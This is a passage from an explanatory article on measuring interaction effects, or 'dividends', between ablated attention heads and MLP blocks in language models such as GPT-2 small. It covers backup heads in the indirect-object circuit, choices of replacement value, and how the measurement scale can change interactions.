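noising: v({M, B}) − v({B}) = m({M}) + m({M, B})

Denoising gives the component's own dividend, and noising adds the dividend it shares with its bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this shared dividend the mediated interaction, or INT:

INT = v({M, B}) − v({M}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

A negative INT means the component matters less when the rest of the input is clean. In GPT-2 small, name-mover head 9.9 has a denoising effect of 2.575 and an INT of −2.281, so its noising effect is 0.294. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component, so each additional component needs only two new runs per pair of prompts.

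Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which the bypass is essential. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. In a corrupted run on random words, restoring only the head's clean output does not bring back the answer, because the bypass still carries some other word in place of "Peace". Corrupting the head in the clean run removes the answer. The head's own dividend is therefore zero, and its whole effect is interaction with the bypass. Restoring only the neuron's clean output does bring back the answer, because that output already includes the contributions of the head and the word "Peace".

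In the patching game, a "present" component has exactly the output it had on the clean prompt, even when everything around it is corrupted. In the ablation games described earlier, an intact head recomputes its output from whatever input still reaches it. The same head can therefore have different dividends in the two games.

### When the interaction is small

INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component and its bypass, and on how curved the rest of the model is. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in what M and B deliver to the residual stream, and let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final score. The four runs correspond to the corners of a parallelogram P with sides δ_M and δ_B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that if Ψ is smooth,

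INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over P. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on P)

The proof compares how much Ψ changes along two opposite sides of the parallelogram. Both sides run along δ_M, with the bypass corrupted for denoising and clean for noising. The two changes differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M varies along δ_B, and the second derivative measures this variation. For example, if z is a single number that starts at 0 and moves by 1 for each player, and Ψ(z) = z², then INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The formula also gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

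INT is zero if the change of prompt doesn't move the component or doesn't move its bypass. It is also zero if their effects on Ψ add up over P, as they do when Ψ is affine there (a constant plus a linear function). Neither condition requires Ψ to be smooth. INT can also be zero because positive and negative curvature cancel in the average. An INT of zero on one pair of prompts therefore doesn't show that the component works independently of its bypass.

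The bound explains why noising and denoising tend to agree when the prompts differ by a single word, because δ_M and δ_B are then usually both small. The condition about adding up explains results on models built with Tracr, which compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, so changing one variable often doesn't affect how the model uses the others. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no INT as large as 0.00001. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on compiled models, and a method that ignores interactions could do well on these tests but fail on a trained network.

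### What to report with a dividend

Published results mix these conventions, sometimes within one paper. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also define a cross-interaction, which is a damage dividend, for components that the experimenter patches at the same time. It is negative when one head depends on information from another, although the same kind of dependence on the bypass makes INT positive. The term "natural indirect effect" is also ambiguous. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the effect from noising, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whereas the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it as the effect from denoising.

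Anyone reporting a dividend should therefore state the game, the reference state and the sign convention. The reference state includes the values that replace the outputs of ablated components or, in a patching experiment, the two prompts. For components 1 and 2 of the example, a full report would give a dividend of +3 in the damage game, measured from the intact network with component 3 present. It would also explain that a positive sign means the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

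## What have dividends shown about the parts of real networks?

Three studies from 2026 measured dividends between attention heads while a model completed sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the correct answer, "Bob", is the indirect object of "gave". All three studies used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It is far weaker than current models, but its circuit for this task is unusually well documented. A team led by Kevin Wang mapped the circuit by hand and published it in 2023. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang's team ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones, which few circuit studies have done. Researchers can therefore compare a dividend between two of these heads with an independent description of what the heads do.

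The three studies start from the intact model, so they report dividends of the damage game. A pair's dividend in this game is positive when the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

To answer correctly, the model has to detect that "Alice" occurs twice and then output the other name. Wang's team sorted the circuit's 26 heads by role.

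| Group | Number of heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect the repeated name and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name, the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Raise the score of the remaining name |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Provide another route for raising that score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of names that other heads are copying |

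The negative name movers work against the correct answer here, so ablating them widens the margin between "Bob" and "Alice". They may still be useful on ordinary text. Erramilli notes that suppressing copied names can improve a model's overall calibration while lowering its score on this task.

### Dividends between groups of heads

Erramilli treats the name movers, the backups and the negative name movers as three players, and ablates each group as a whole. In the first comparison, which uses mean ablation on a single sentence template, removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.463 and removing the backups lowers it by 0.350. If the two groups worked independently, removing both would lower the margin by 0.813. Removing both lowers it by 1.869, so the pair's dividend is 1.055 (the published figures are rounded).

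More than half of the joint damage therefore comes from the pair's interaction. Erramilli imagines a sentence on which the intact model prefers "Bob" by 1.5. Subtracting the sum of the separate losses would leave "Bob" ahead by about 0.69, but subtracting the measured joint loss puts "Alice" ahead by 0.37.

The dividend between the name movers and the negative name movers is larger still. Erramilli measured it on 128 pairs of names in eight versions of the prompt, made from four wordings and two orders of the names. On average, ablating the name movers lowers the margin by 0.304, and ablating the negative name movers raises it by 2.270. If these effects were independent, ablating both groups would raise the margin by 1.966. It rises by only 0.136, so the dividend is 1.830 (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 2.08).

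On the same eight versions, the dividend between the name movers and the backups averages about 1.08, and the one between the backups and the negative heads about 0.5. The three pairwise dividends rank in the same order in every version, and also under zero ablation. Dividing by the number of possible head pairs sharpens the contrast, since there are six pairs of a name mover and a negative head but 24 of a name mover and a backup. Per pair, name movers interact 6.8 times as strongly with negative heads as with backups. A three-way term of 0.319 remains after subtracting the single and pair terms, so pairwise interactions don't fully describe even these three groups.

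The dividend is large because the negative heads suppress names that other heads have already begun to copy. While the name movers are writing "Bob", the negative heads have a strong signal to suppress, and ablating them restores it. Once the name movers are ablated, little of that signal is left, so ablating the negative heads raises the margin by only 0.440.

A pair dividend is symmetric, so the same 1.830 also measures how much the effect of ablating the name movers depends on the negative heads. The drop from ablating the name movers is 0.304 when the negative heads are intact and 2.134 when they are already ablated. The negative heads cushion the loss of the name movers by suppressing less, not by supplying the missing name. An experimenter who saw only these two drops could easily mistake them for backups.

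### Predicting ablations that nobody has run

Ablating entire groups is an extreme test, so Erramilli also asked whether the interactions help predict the effect of ablating other subsets. This experiment covered 239 subsets of the 13 heads, on one template with 256 pairs of names. It included many subsets with at least two name movers missing, because backup is easiest to see there.

Erramilli started with a model without interactions. It estimates the damage based on how many heads are missing from each group, using a separate curve for each group, so losing four backups can do more than twice as much damage as losing two. Its average error on held-out subsets was 0.386 logits. Giving every head its own fixed effect only reduced the error to 0.379.

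Erramilli then added one interaction at a time, each the product of the fractions missing from two groups. The product for the name movers and the negative heads reduced the error to 0.259. The product for the name movers and the backups reduced it only to 0.377, and the product for the backups and the negative heads didn't reduce it. With all three products, the error was 0.236.

The backup term gives only a small gain, even though the group dividend is about 1. According to Erramilli, an interaction can be strong when both groups are entirely absent but still matter little on average if few tested subsets come close to that state.

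These terms are based on the number of missing heads, so they don't identify any individual pair of heads as responsible. The groups come from the earlier work, not from these terms.

### The sum of all dividends between a head and a removed set

Suppose an experimenter has removed the three name movers and wants to know how another head, u, interacts with them. Seven dividends describe these interactions: three for pairs of u and one name mover, three for trios of u and two name movers, and one for all four heads together. Gong and colleagues prove that the sum of the seven can be measured without finding any of them separately.

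Let S be the removed set. By the inverse Möbius transform, the damage w(S ∪ {u}) is the sum of the dividends of all groups inside S ∪ {u}, and w(S) is the sum over all groups inside S. Every group without u appears in both sums. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the groups that contain u:

w(S ∪ {u}) − w(S) = Σ_{R⊆S} m_w(R ∪ {u})

The left-hand side is the damage from ablating u after S has gone. On the right, the term for R = ∅ is w({u}), the damage from ablating u in the intact model. Moving it to the left gives

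[w(S ∪ {u}) − w(S)] − w({u}) = Σ_{∅≠R⊆S} m_w(R ∪ {u})

When S is removed, a head's effect therefore grows by the sum of the dividends of every set made up of the head and one or more members of S. This is exact for any network and any metric. It is the earlier rule for discrete derivatives, applied to one component in the damage game.

The result saves many runs. All candidates share the intact run and the run without S, and each candidate needs only two more. For the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the intact one, compared with 567 for the pair dividends alone. However, the terms can cancel. A head with a pair dividend of +1 and a trio dividend of −1 shows no growth, although it interacts with the removed set in two ways.

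Gong and colleagues use the growth to search for backup heads. They calculate the change in the logits of all 50,257 entries in the model's vocabulary, so each dividend is a vector. To rank the heads by a single number, they take the squared size of the change, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model assigns to the entries, and subtract its value before the removal from its value afterwards.

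The exact sum holds for the changes in the logits, but not for this squared score. Squaring also discards the direction of an effect, so a head that becomes more harmful after the removal can rank as high as one that becomes more helpful.

### How well the growth identifies backup heads

Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with the eight backup heads that Wang's team had documented. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

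| Basis of the ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard attribution method applied to the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Sum of the pair dividends with the name movers | 0.927 |
| Growth, including all orders | 0.941 |

Comparing the heads before and after the removal helps more than measuring them only afterward, because many heads matter in both states. The pair dividends alone do almost as well as the full sum, so higher-order dividends add little to this ranking.

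The ranking scores 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads and six of its top twenty are documented backups. With just eight backups among 141 candidates, a ranking can score well and still have many other heads near the top.

The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the overall change in the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets gave an average score of 0.40, no better than chance, so disturbing the model by a similar amount is not enough to expose the backups.

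Another, less favourable control ranked heads by how closely their activity correlates with that of the name movers. It scored 0.93 without any ablation, because backups tend to be active on the same inputs as the name movers. Recovering the labels therefore doesn't by itself show that the growth measures something new. Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found compensate for the loss. They removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely.

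This is stronger evidence of compensation than the ranking, because it comes from intervening on the response itself. But the top-ranked heads are only rough substitutes for the documented backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with the top-ranked heads, the margin differed by 0.99 from the margin when they ablated the name movers with the documented backups. With random heads in place of the top-ranked ones, the difference was 1.24.

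### Individual backup heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same kind of growth directly on the margin, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. They replaced each ablated head's output with its output on the pair's second prompt, in which no name is repeated. The next table treats the three name movers as a single player, so by the formula above, each dividend in the last column is the sum of the head's seven dividends with the name movers, one for each nonempty set of them.

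| Backup head | Damage with name movers intact | Damage after their removal | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have dividends near zero, although Wang's team described all three as behaving like name movers. Each has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. The three heads may do the same job as the name movers, but by this measure they don't compensate when the name movers are missing.

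How Wang's team chose the backups helps to explain this. They listed heads whose direct effect on the margin exceeded a 2% threshold after they removed the name movers, and they called the choice arbitrary. This criterion doesn't require the effect to have grown, so a head that makes the same modest contribution before and after the removal can qualify.

Most of the interaction comes from two other heads. Head 10.2 has a small effect at first and about six times as much after the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 works against the correct answer while the name movers are intact and supports it once they are gone. According to Wang's team, head 11.2 attends mostly to the repeated name and promotes it, which is unusual for a backup head.

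The eight dividends add up to 1.06, almost exactly the group dividend of 1.055 from Erramilli. The match is probably a coincidence, because Erramilli's figure also includes the dividends of groups with several backup heads, and the two studies used different prompts and replacement values. But the interaction for the backups taken together is clearly positive in both studies. In the head-level results, more than half of the total comes from head 11.2.

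These results are also compatible with the ranking by Gong and colleagues, in which only half of the documented backups reached the top eight. But the two studies differ in several ways. Gong and colleagues set ablated outputs to zero and measured the change in all the logits, so a head could rank highly without affecting the margin between the two names. So a near-zero dividend in one study doesn't rule out a larger one in the other.

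The patching interaction INT, which compares a head with everything that bypasses it, is not a substitute for these dividends. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, a head's interaction with the whole model doesn't reveal which other heads it interacts with. For example, head 10.10 has an INT of −0.37, meaning that it matters less when the rest of the input is clean. But its dividend with the name movers shows that they don't make it redundant, at least when the experimenter ablates them as a group.

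### The same sign can come from different mechanisms

If ablating B does damage d₀ while A is intact and d₁ after A is removed, the pair's dividend in the damage game is d₁ − d₀. It is positive whenever d₁ is higher, even if both numbers are negative. The following examples from the same circuit show how much information is lost when only the difference is reported.

| A, removed first | B, ablated second | d₀ | d₁ | Dividend |
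|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Backup heads | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Name movers | Negative name movers | −2.27 | −0.44 | 1.83 |
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | Negative name mover 10.7 | −1.25 | −0.62 | 0.63 |
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | Induction head 5.5 | 1.08 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| The 26 circuit heads | The other 118 heads | 1.44 | −1.08 | −2.52 |

The first two rows use Erramilli's group ablations, and the others use results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The dividend is positive in the first row because a helpful group becomes more important, and in the second because a harmful group becomes less harmful. These mechanisms, backup and conditional suppression, are almost opposites, and suppression has the larger dividend.

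The two rows with head 8.6 show that one form of dependence can also produce both signs. Removing 8.6 roughly halves the effects of heads 10.7 and 5.5. Its dividend with 10.7 is positive because 10.7 harms the answer, while its dividend with 5.5 is negative because 5.5 helps. Other pairs of the same kinds show the same signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive dividends, from 0.11 to 0.63, for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. For the 36 pairs mentioned earlier, which combine an S-inhibition head with a head that detects the repeated name, the dividends range from −0.004 to −0.503.

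More generally, if removing A reduces B's effect d₀ to a fraction λ of its size, the dividend is λd₀ − d₀ = −(1 − λ)d₀, which has the opposite sign to d₀. To tell dependence from backup, we therefore need to know whether B was helping or hurting before A was removed.

The last row expresses as a dividend the earlier result that ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Subtracting the separate losses of 4.75 and 1.44 from the joint loss of 3.68 gives −2.52 (calculated before rounding). Ablating every head did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result isn't due to a few extreme prompts. If the other heads only depended on the circuit, ablating it could reduce their benefit to zero, but here they become harmful. Dependence therefore explains only part of the negative dividend.

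Positive growth can occur without any specialised relation between the heads. A transformer rescales its residual stream before passing it to each layer, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating some heads changes the scale, which can amplify or weaken the influence of all the others. Gong and colleagues removed this effect by fixing the scaling factors at their values from the intact model. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The area under the curve rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

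Rescaling therefore doesn't explain the backups in this circuit, but it accounts for some of the growth elsewhere. An interaction found in a less familiar network could come from backup, suppression or normalisation. Reporting d₀ and d₁ along with the dividend would narrow down the possible causes, and interventions such as freezing a response or fixing the scaling factors can test those that remain.

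### Other tasks and models

MLP blocks in GPT-2 small also interact in both directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. Earlier work had described the first four MLP blocks as mostly forming a chain, in which later blocks rely on earlier ones. A pure chain should give negative damage dividends, because ablating one block removes some of the input that the next one uses.

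Four of the six pairs fit this prediction, but the two that pair the third block with a neighbour do not. Under mean ablation, removing the second block has an effect of 0.374, removing the third has an effect of 0.517, and removing both has an effect of 1.107. Their dividend is therefore +0.216, and that of the third and fourth blocks is +0.134. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the third block partly duplicates its neighbours. Unlike the heads in the name task, these blocks have no independent record of group ablations that could confirm this reading.

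Evidence from larger models is less detailed. Gong and colleagues applied their method to eight models from six other families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They removed induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, instead of name movers. They then added the heads with the most growth to the incomplete circuit and checked how well it matched the full model's response to the removal. These heads improved the match more than random heads did in all eight models. They also did better than a harder control, the next strongest induction heads in each model, in five of the eight. Conditional effects occur well beyond GPT-2, but knowing what kind of head to look for often works about as well as measuring these effects.

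Gong and colleagues also tested whether a head's growth score predicts how much repair the head performs, which they measured by freezing the head. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of heads, but it averaged only 0.12, so the growth score is a weak guide to an individual head's contribution outside the best-studied case.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, returned to the name task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Khemais edited a component's weights to remove its contribution, then let the rest of the model recompute. For two components in different layers, the paper's formula isolates the remainder that neither edit explains separately. Writing out the terms shows that this remainder is the pair's damage dividend with the opposite sign. Khemais measured a non-zero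 interaction between layers on three of the five task instances, and describes the overall evidence as mixed. One component appeared in the circuits for all five instances, while others appeared only in some. A dividend measured on one sentence may therefore not carry over to another, even within the same task.

### Do interactions matter for choosing heads?

Butler and colleagues tested whether knowing about interactions helps with a practical problem, removing many heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while keeping its answers accurate. They removed heads from three layers at a time: the first three, three in the middle or the last three. Each range has 96 heads, and they left the rest of the model intact.

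For each range, Butler and colleagues chose 5,000 random subsets of heads, zeroed the other heads and recorded the accuracy on 120 questions about US history. They fitted a linear model to these results, with a fixed effect for each head, and used their method ProxySPEX to fit a second model that also allowed interactions. They then used each model to choose which heads to keep for a given number of removals, and tested these choices on the remaining 111 questions from the same set.

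Heads chosen with interactions gave higher accuracy than those chosen with the linear model in all three ranges and at every level of pruning. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

This is good evidence that interactions affect which heads can be removed from a model without much harm. It is weaker evidence about dividends, because Butler and colleagues report Fourier coefficients. Like Banzhaf interaction indices, these average a joint effect over backgrounds in which about half of the 96 heads are missing. A large coefficient for two heads doesn't show whether they interact in the intact model, or whether they interact when all the other heads are absent.

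Two choices in the set-up may also create interactions. The first is the use of accuracy, which, like any metric with a threshold, can make heads that only add to the same score appear to depend on each other. The second is that Butler and colleagues zeroed some heads in a layer and scaled up the combined output of the rest to compensate. Each head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer remain, which links heads in the same layer by construction. This scaling applies at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain why the interactions grow in later layers.

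In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the few heads that a skill such as mathematics or programming depends on. Their method also ablates many heads at once, but it fits only single-head effects and treats all interactions as noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the five heads it ranked highest for mathematics lowered accuracy on grade-school problems by 41 percentage points, while scores on general language tests fell by only 1 point. Ablating just two of those heads lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems by 35 points.

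Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX. The heads their method found caused a loss of 41.1 points after 300 evaluations, and those ProxySPEX found caused a loss of 41.9 after 500. They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. However, the two methods were not tested under equal conditions. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the evaluations that its developers used, but it searched only 96 heads in the middle layers, whereas the simpler method searched all 1,024.

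Another of their comparisons suggests that interactions do matter for finding the most damaging *set* of heads. One procedure ablates every head separately and takes the five with the largest effects. The other, which needs more computation, removes the head with the largest effect, measures all the others again in the damaged model, and repeats this until it has removed five. Each new measurement includes the dividends between the candidate and the heads already removed.

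| Skill | Loss from five heads chosen at once | Loss from five heads chosen one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Programming | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

The repeated procedure did more damage on all four skills, and the gap was particularly large for swearing. It needed 5,120 evaluations, five times as many as the other procedure. On swearing, the linear fit of Bair and colleagues came close, with a loss of 85.4 points after only 200 evaluations. That fit uses ablations of many heads at once, so its estimate of each head's effect is an average over models in which other heads are also ablated. It can therefore identify some heads that look unimportant in the intact model, even though it has no interaction terms.

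The two studies' results are compatible because their tasks differ. When a skill relies heavily on two heads, they are easy to find, whatever the smaller interactions are. Deciding which half of 96 heads to keep requires predicting the joint effect of dozens of ablations, where many interactions can add up. Even a reliable list of important heads doesn't show what those heads can do together. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had found and ablated most of the others, the model performed poorly on the skills that had seemed to depend on the heads they kept.

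## Which choices in the experiment change the dividends?

The Möbius transform gives exact dividends for any set function, including a badly chosen one. The experimenter determines the set function by choosing what replaces an ablated output, how to measure the answer, which parts of the network to treat as players, and which prompts to use. Changing any of these choices gives a different set function and usually different dividends, even for the same network.

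### The replacement value

Ablating a component removes its information about the current prompt and puts something else in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. The replacement can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one. It can also conflict with the outputs of the intact components and put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

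To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, and the best constant does at most that much. Any extra damage from zero ablation, mean ablation or substituting the output from a randomly drawn prompt therefore comes from spoofing.

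Li and Janson compared the methods on single attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task of completing the sentence about Alice and Bob. They measured damage as the loss relative to the intact model's predictions.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Output on a random prompt | 17.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
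| Output on the same prompt with different names | 88.9% |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Changing only the names causes much less spoofing because the rest of the sentence stays the same, so the replacement rarely conflicts with the intact components.

A replacement value that disrupts the network less changes the loss from ablating two components together as well as the losses from ablating each alone, so it can make the pair's damage dividend larger or smaller. With optimal ablation, the best constant for one head may depend on which other heads are intact, so the experimenter has to either fix the constants once or search again for every subset.

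For groups of heads, Erramilli measured damage dividends with both mean and zero ablation, on the same eight versions of the prompt.

| Groups | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| All three groups | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Negative name movers alone | −2.27 | −2.34 |
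| Name movers alone | 0.30 | −0.12 |

The pair dividends keep their signs and order, and none changes by more than a fifth. The three-way dividend nearly doubles. The name movers' own dividend changes sign, to −0.12, so zeroing these heads, which promote the correct name, slightly raises that name's margin. Erramilli doesn't report the −0.12, but it follows from the other figures. It has no confidence interval and may not differ from zero, but the loss of 0.30 under mean ablation has disappeared.

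States that never occur when a network runs normally can produce misleading results, even if the network's program is known. Erramilli used the Tracr compiler to build a model that stores the answer to a yes-or-no question in two coordinates, one for True and one for False. Setting both to zero creates a state in which the answer is neither. The model's predictions were then worse than always guessing the average. Erramilli attributes this to the artificial state rather than concluding that the coordinates are harmful.

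When the replacement comes from another prompt, the difference between the prompts determines what information the ablation removes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared two kinds of second prompt for the name task, one that swaps the two names, so the sentence still repeats a name, and one that uses three different names. With the swap, the interaction between a head and its bypass nearly vanishes, and noising and denoising rank the heads of GPT-2 small similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three different names, the correlation is 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

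Head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, ranks second by noising when the second prompt has three different names. It falls out of the top 26 when the second prompt is the swapped one. The head works the same way on the original sentence in both experiments, but the swapped prompt also repeats a name, so replacing the head's output removes little of what it detected.

An earlier paper on model inputs, *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), used the dividends themselves to choose the replacement. The players are inputs such as image patches, and an absent input takes a baseline value. Ren and colleagues show that a wrong baseline can split one interaction into several. This can happen with the function (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at inputs 3 and 4, where the output is 1.

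| Baselines | m(∅) | m(1) | m(2) | m(1, 2) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −4 | −3 | 6 | −1 and 0 |

With baselines of 2 and 3, removing either input makes the product zero, so only the pair has a dividend. With baselines of 1, the factors don't become zero, so the product also produces lower-order dividends. Ren and colleagues therefore look for the baselines that leave the fewest sizeable dividends. Testing every group would take too long, so in practice they penalise low-order effects.

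They also scored several baselines on 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs. The score combines the effects that masking failed to remove with those it created, so lower is better. The mean baseline scored better than the zero baseline on the digits (0.30 against 1.17) but worse on the photographs (0.80 against 0.66). The learned baselines scored best on both, with 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs.

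This method assumes that the simplest description is the right one. That is a reasonable way to choose a baseline, but someone who picks a baseline because it leaves few dividends can't then cite the small number as a discovery about the network.

### The scale of the output

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.16 when components 1 and 2 are both ablated, 0.32 when only one is intact, and 0.64 when both are intact. Each component doubles the probability, whether or not the other is intact. The last scale in the table is the average number of answers one would have to sample before getting a right one, negated so that higher is better.

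| Scale | Neither intact | One intact | Both intact | Pair's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Log-probability | −1.83 | −1.14 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −1.66 | −0.75 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Samples needed (negative) | −6.25 | −3.13 | −1.56 | −1.56 |

The same four runs give synergy, independence or redundancy, depending on the scale. None of the four scales is absurd, and all rank the runs in the same order.

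Statisticians have long known that an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In one of their examples, compared with people who neither smoke nor have been exposed to asbestos, lung cancer is 21.7 times as common among people who only smoke, 10.2 times among those exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times among those with both risk factors. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9 for people with both, so the interaction is positive on that scale, although not statistically significant. Multiplying the relative risks predicts 221.3, so the interaction is strongly negative on a log scale.

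The researchers in that study needed the additive scale because they wanted to know whether asbestos workers should get special help to stop smoking, which depends on how many cases quitting would prevent. The purpose of an ablation study can also guide the choice of scale. Someone who cares about how often a model answers correctly needs probabilities, while someone who wants to know how heads combine in the residual stream has better reason to use logits.

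Some interactions survive every rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. To find them, sort the scores that enter a dividend from highest to lowest, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on, and let P_k be the sum of the first k signs in the Möbius formula. Since all the signs add up to zero, the dividend can be written as

m = Σ_k P_k (v_k − v_{k+1})

Rescaling can change the size of the gaps between successive scores but can't make them negative. It therefore can't reverse the dividend's sign if no two of the running totals P_k at these gaps have opposite signs. In the probability example, the total is 1 after the highest score and −1 after the two tied scores, so rescaling can give the dividend either sign.

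Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues proved this rule for epistasis, geneticists' term for interactions between mutations, in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* (2017). For a group of n mutations, the share of possible fitness orders that fix the sign of the highest-order interaction is 2/(2^(n−1) + 1). This is two thirds for a pair and 40% for a trio, but only about 0.4% for a group of ten. High-order dividends are therefore especially sensitive to the choice of scale.

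All four group dividends in the three-component example pass the test. Components 1 and 2 are perfect backups for each other, so adding one when the other is present leaves the score unchanged on any scale. Squaring every score still changes the sizes of the dividends, from −2 to −4 for the pair and from −1 to −5 for the trio.

For two components without tied scores, the dividend keeps its sign under every order-preserving change of scale exactly when at least one component's effect reverses direction depending on whether the other is present. According to *Rank orders and signed interactions in evolutionary biology*, checking for such reversals can miss interactions among three mutations, because some rank orders with no reversals are incompatible with additive effects.

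GPT-2 small has interactions of both kinds. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that it lowers the margin by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. No rescaling of the average margin can remove this interaction. Erramilli's dividend of 1.83 between the name movers and the negative heads is larger but less robust to rescaling. Under mean ablation, removing the name movers always lowers the margin and removing the negative heads always raises it, so some rescaling would make the two effects additive. Under zero ablation an effect does reverse, but the reversal depends on the small and uncertain value of −0.12.

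Berrington de González and Cox warn against counting only reversals as real interactions, because this would miss many important ones. They also advise against adopting a scale that nobody can interpret just to make an interaction disappear.

A curved scale can create interactions among many components. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a curve that levels off. An analysis that ignored the curve found interactions among up to four mutations. Accuracy and probability also have a floor and a ceiling, and *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists such bounded scales among the cases where interactions appear or disappear depending on the scale.

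Sailer and Harms also suggest separating the two causes by plotting each measured result against the prediction from additive effects alone. A smooth bend in the plot points to the scale, while scatter around the bend points to interactions between particular mutations. Five of their seven experimental data sets had a bend. After they corrected for the bend, significant interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven and accounted for 12.7% of the variation on average. Their coefficients average over backgrounds, as Fourier coefficients do, but the same plot would work for ablation results.

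The choice of scale explained more in a recent study of human traits. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 significant interactions between sex and a person's inherited predisposition for a trait. Raising the trait to some power or taking its logarithm made 46% of them non-significant. This happened for height, but most of the interactions for testosterone remained significant.

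### The choice of players

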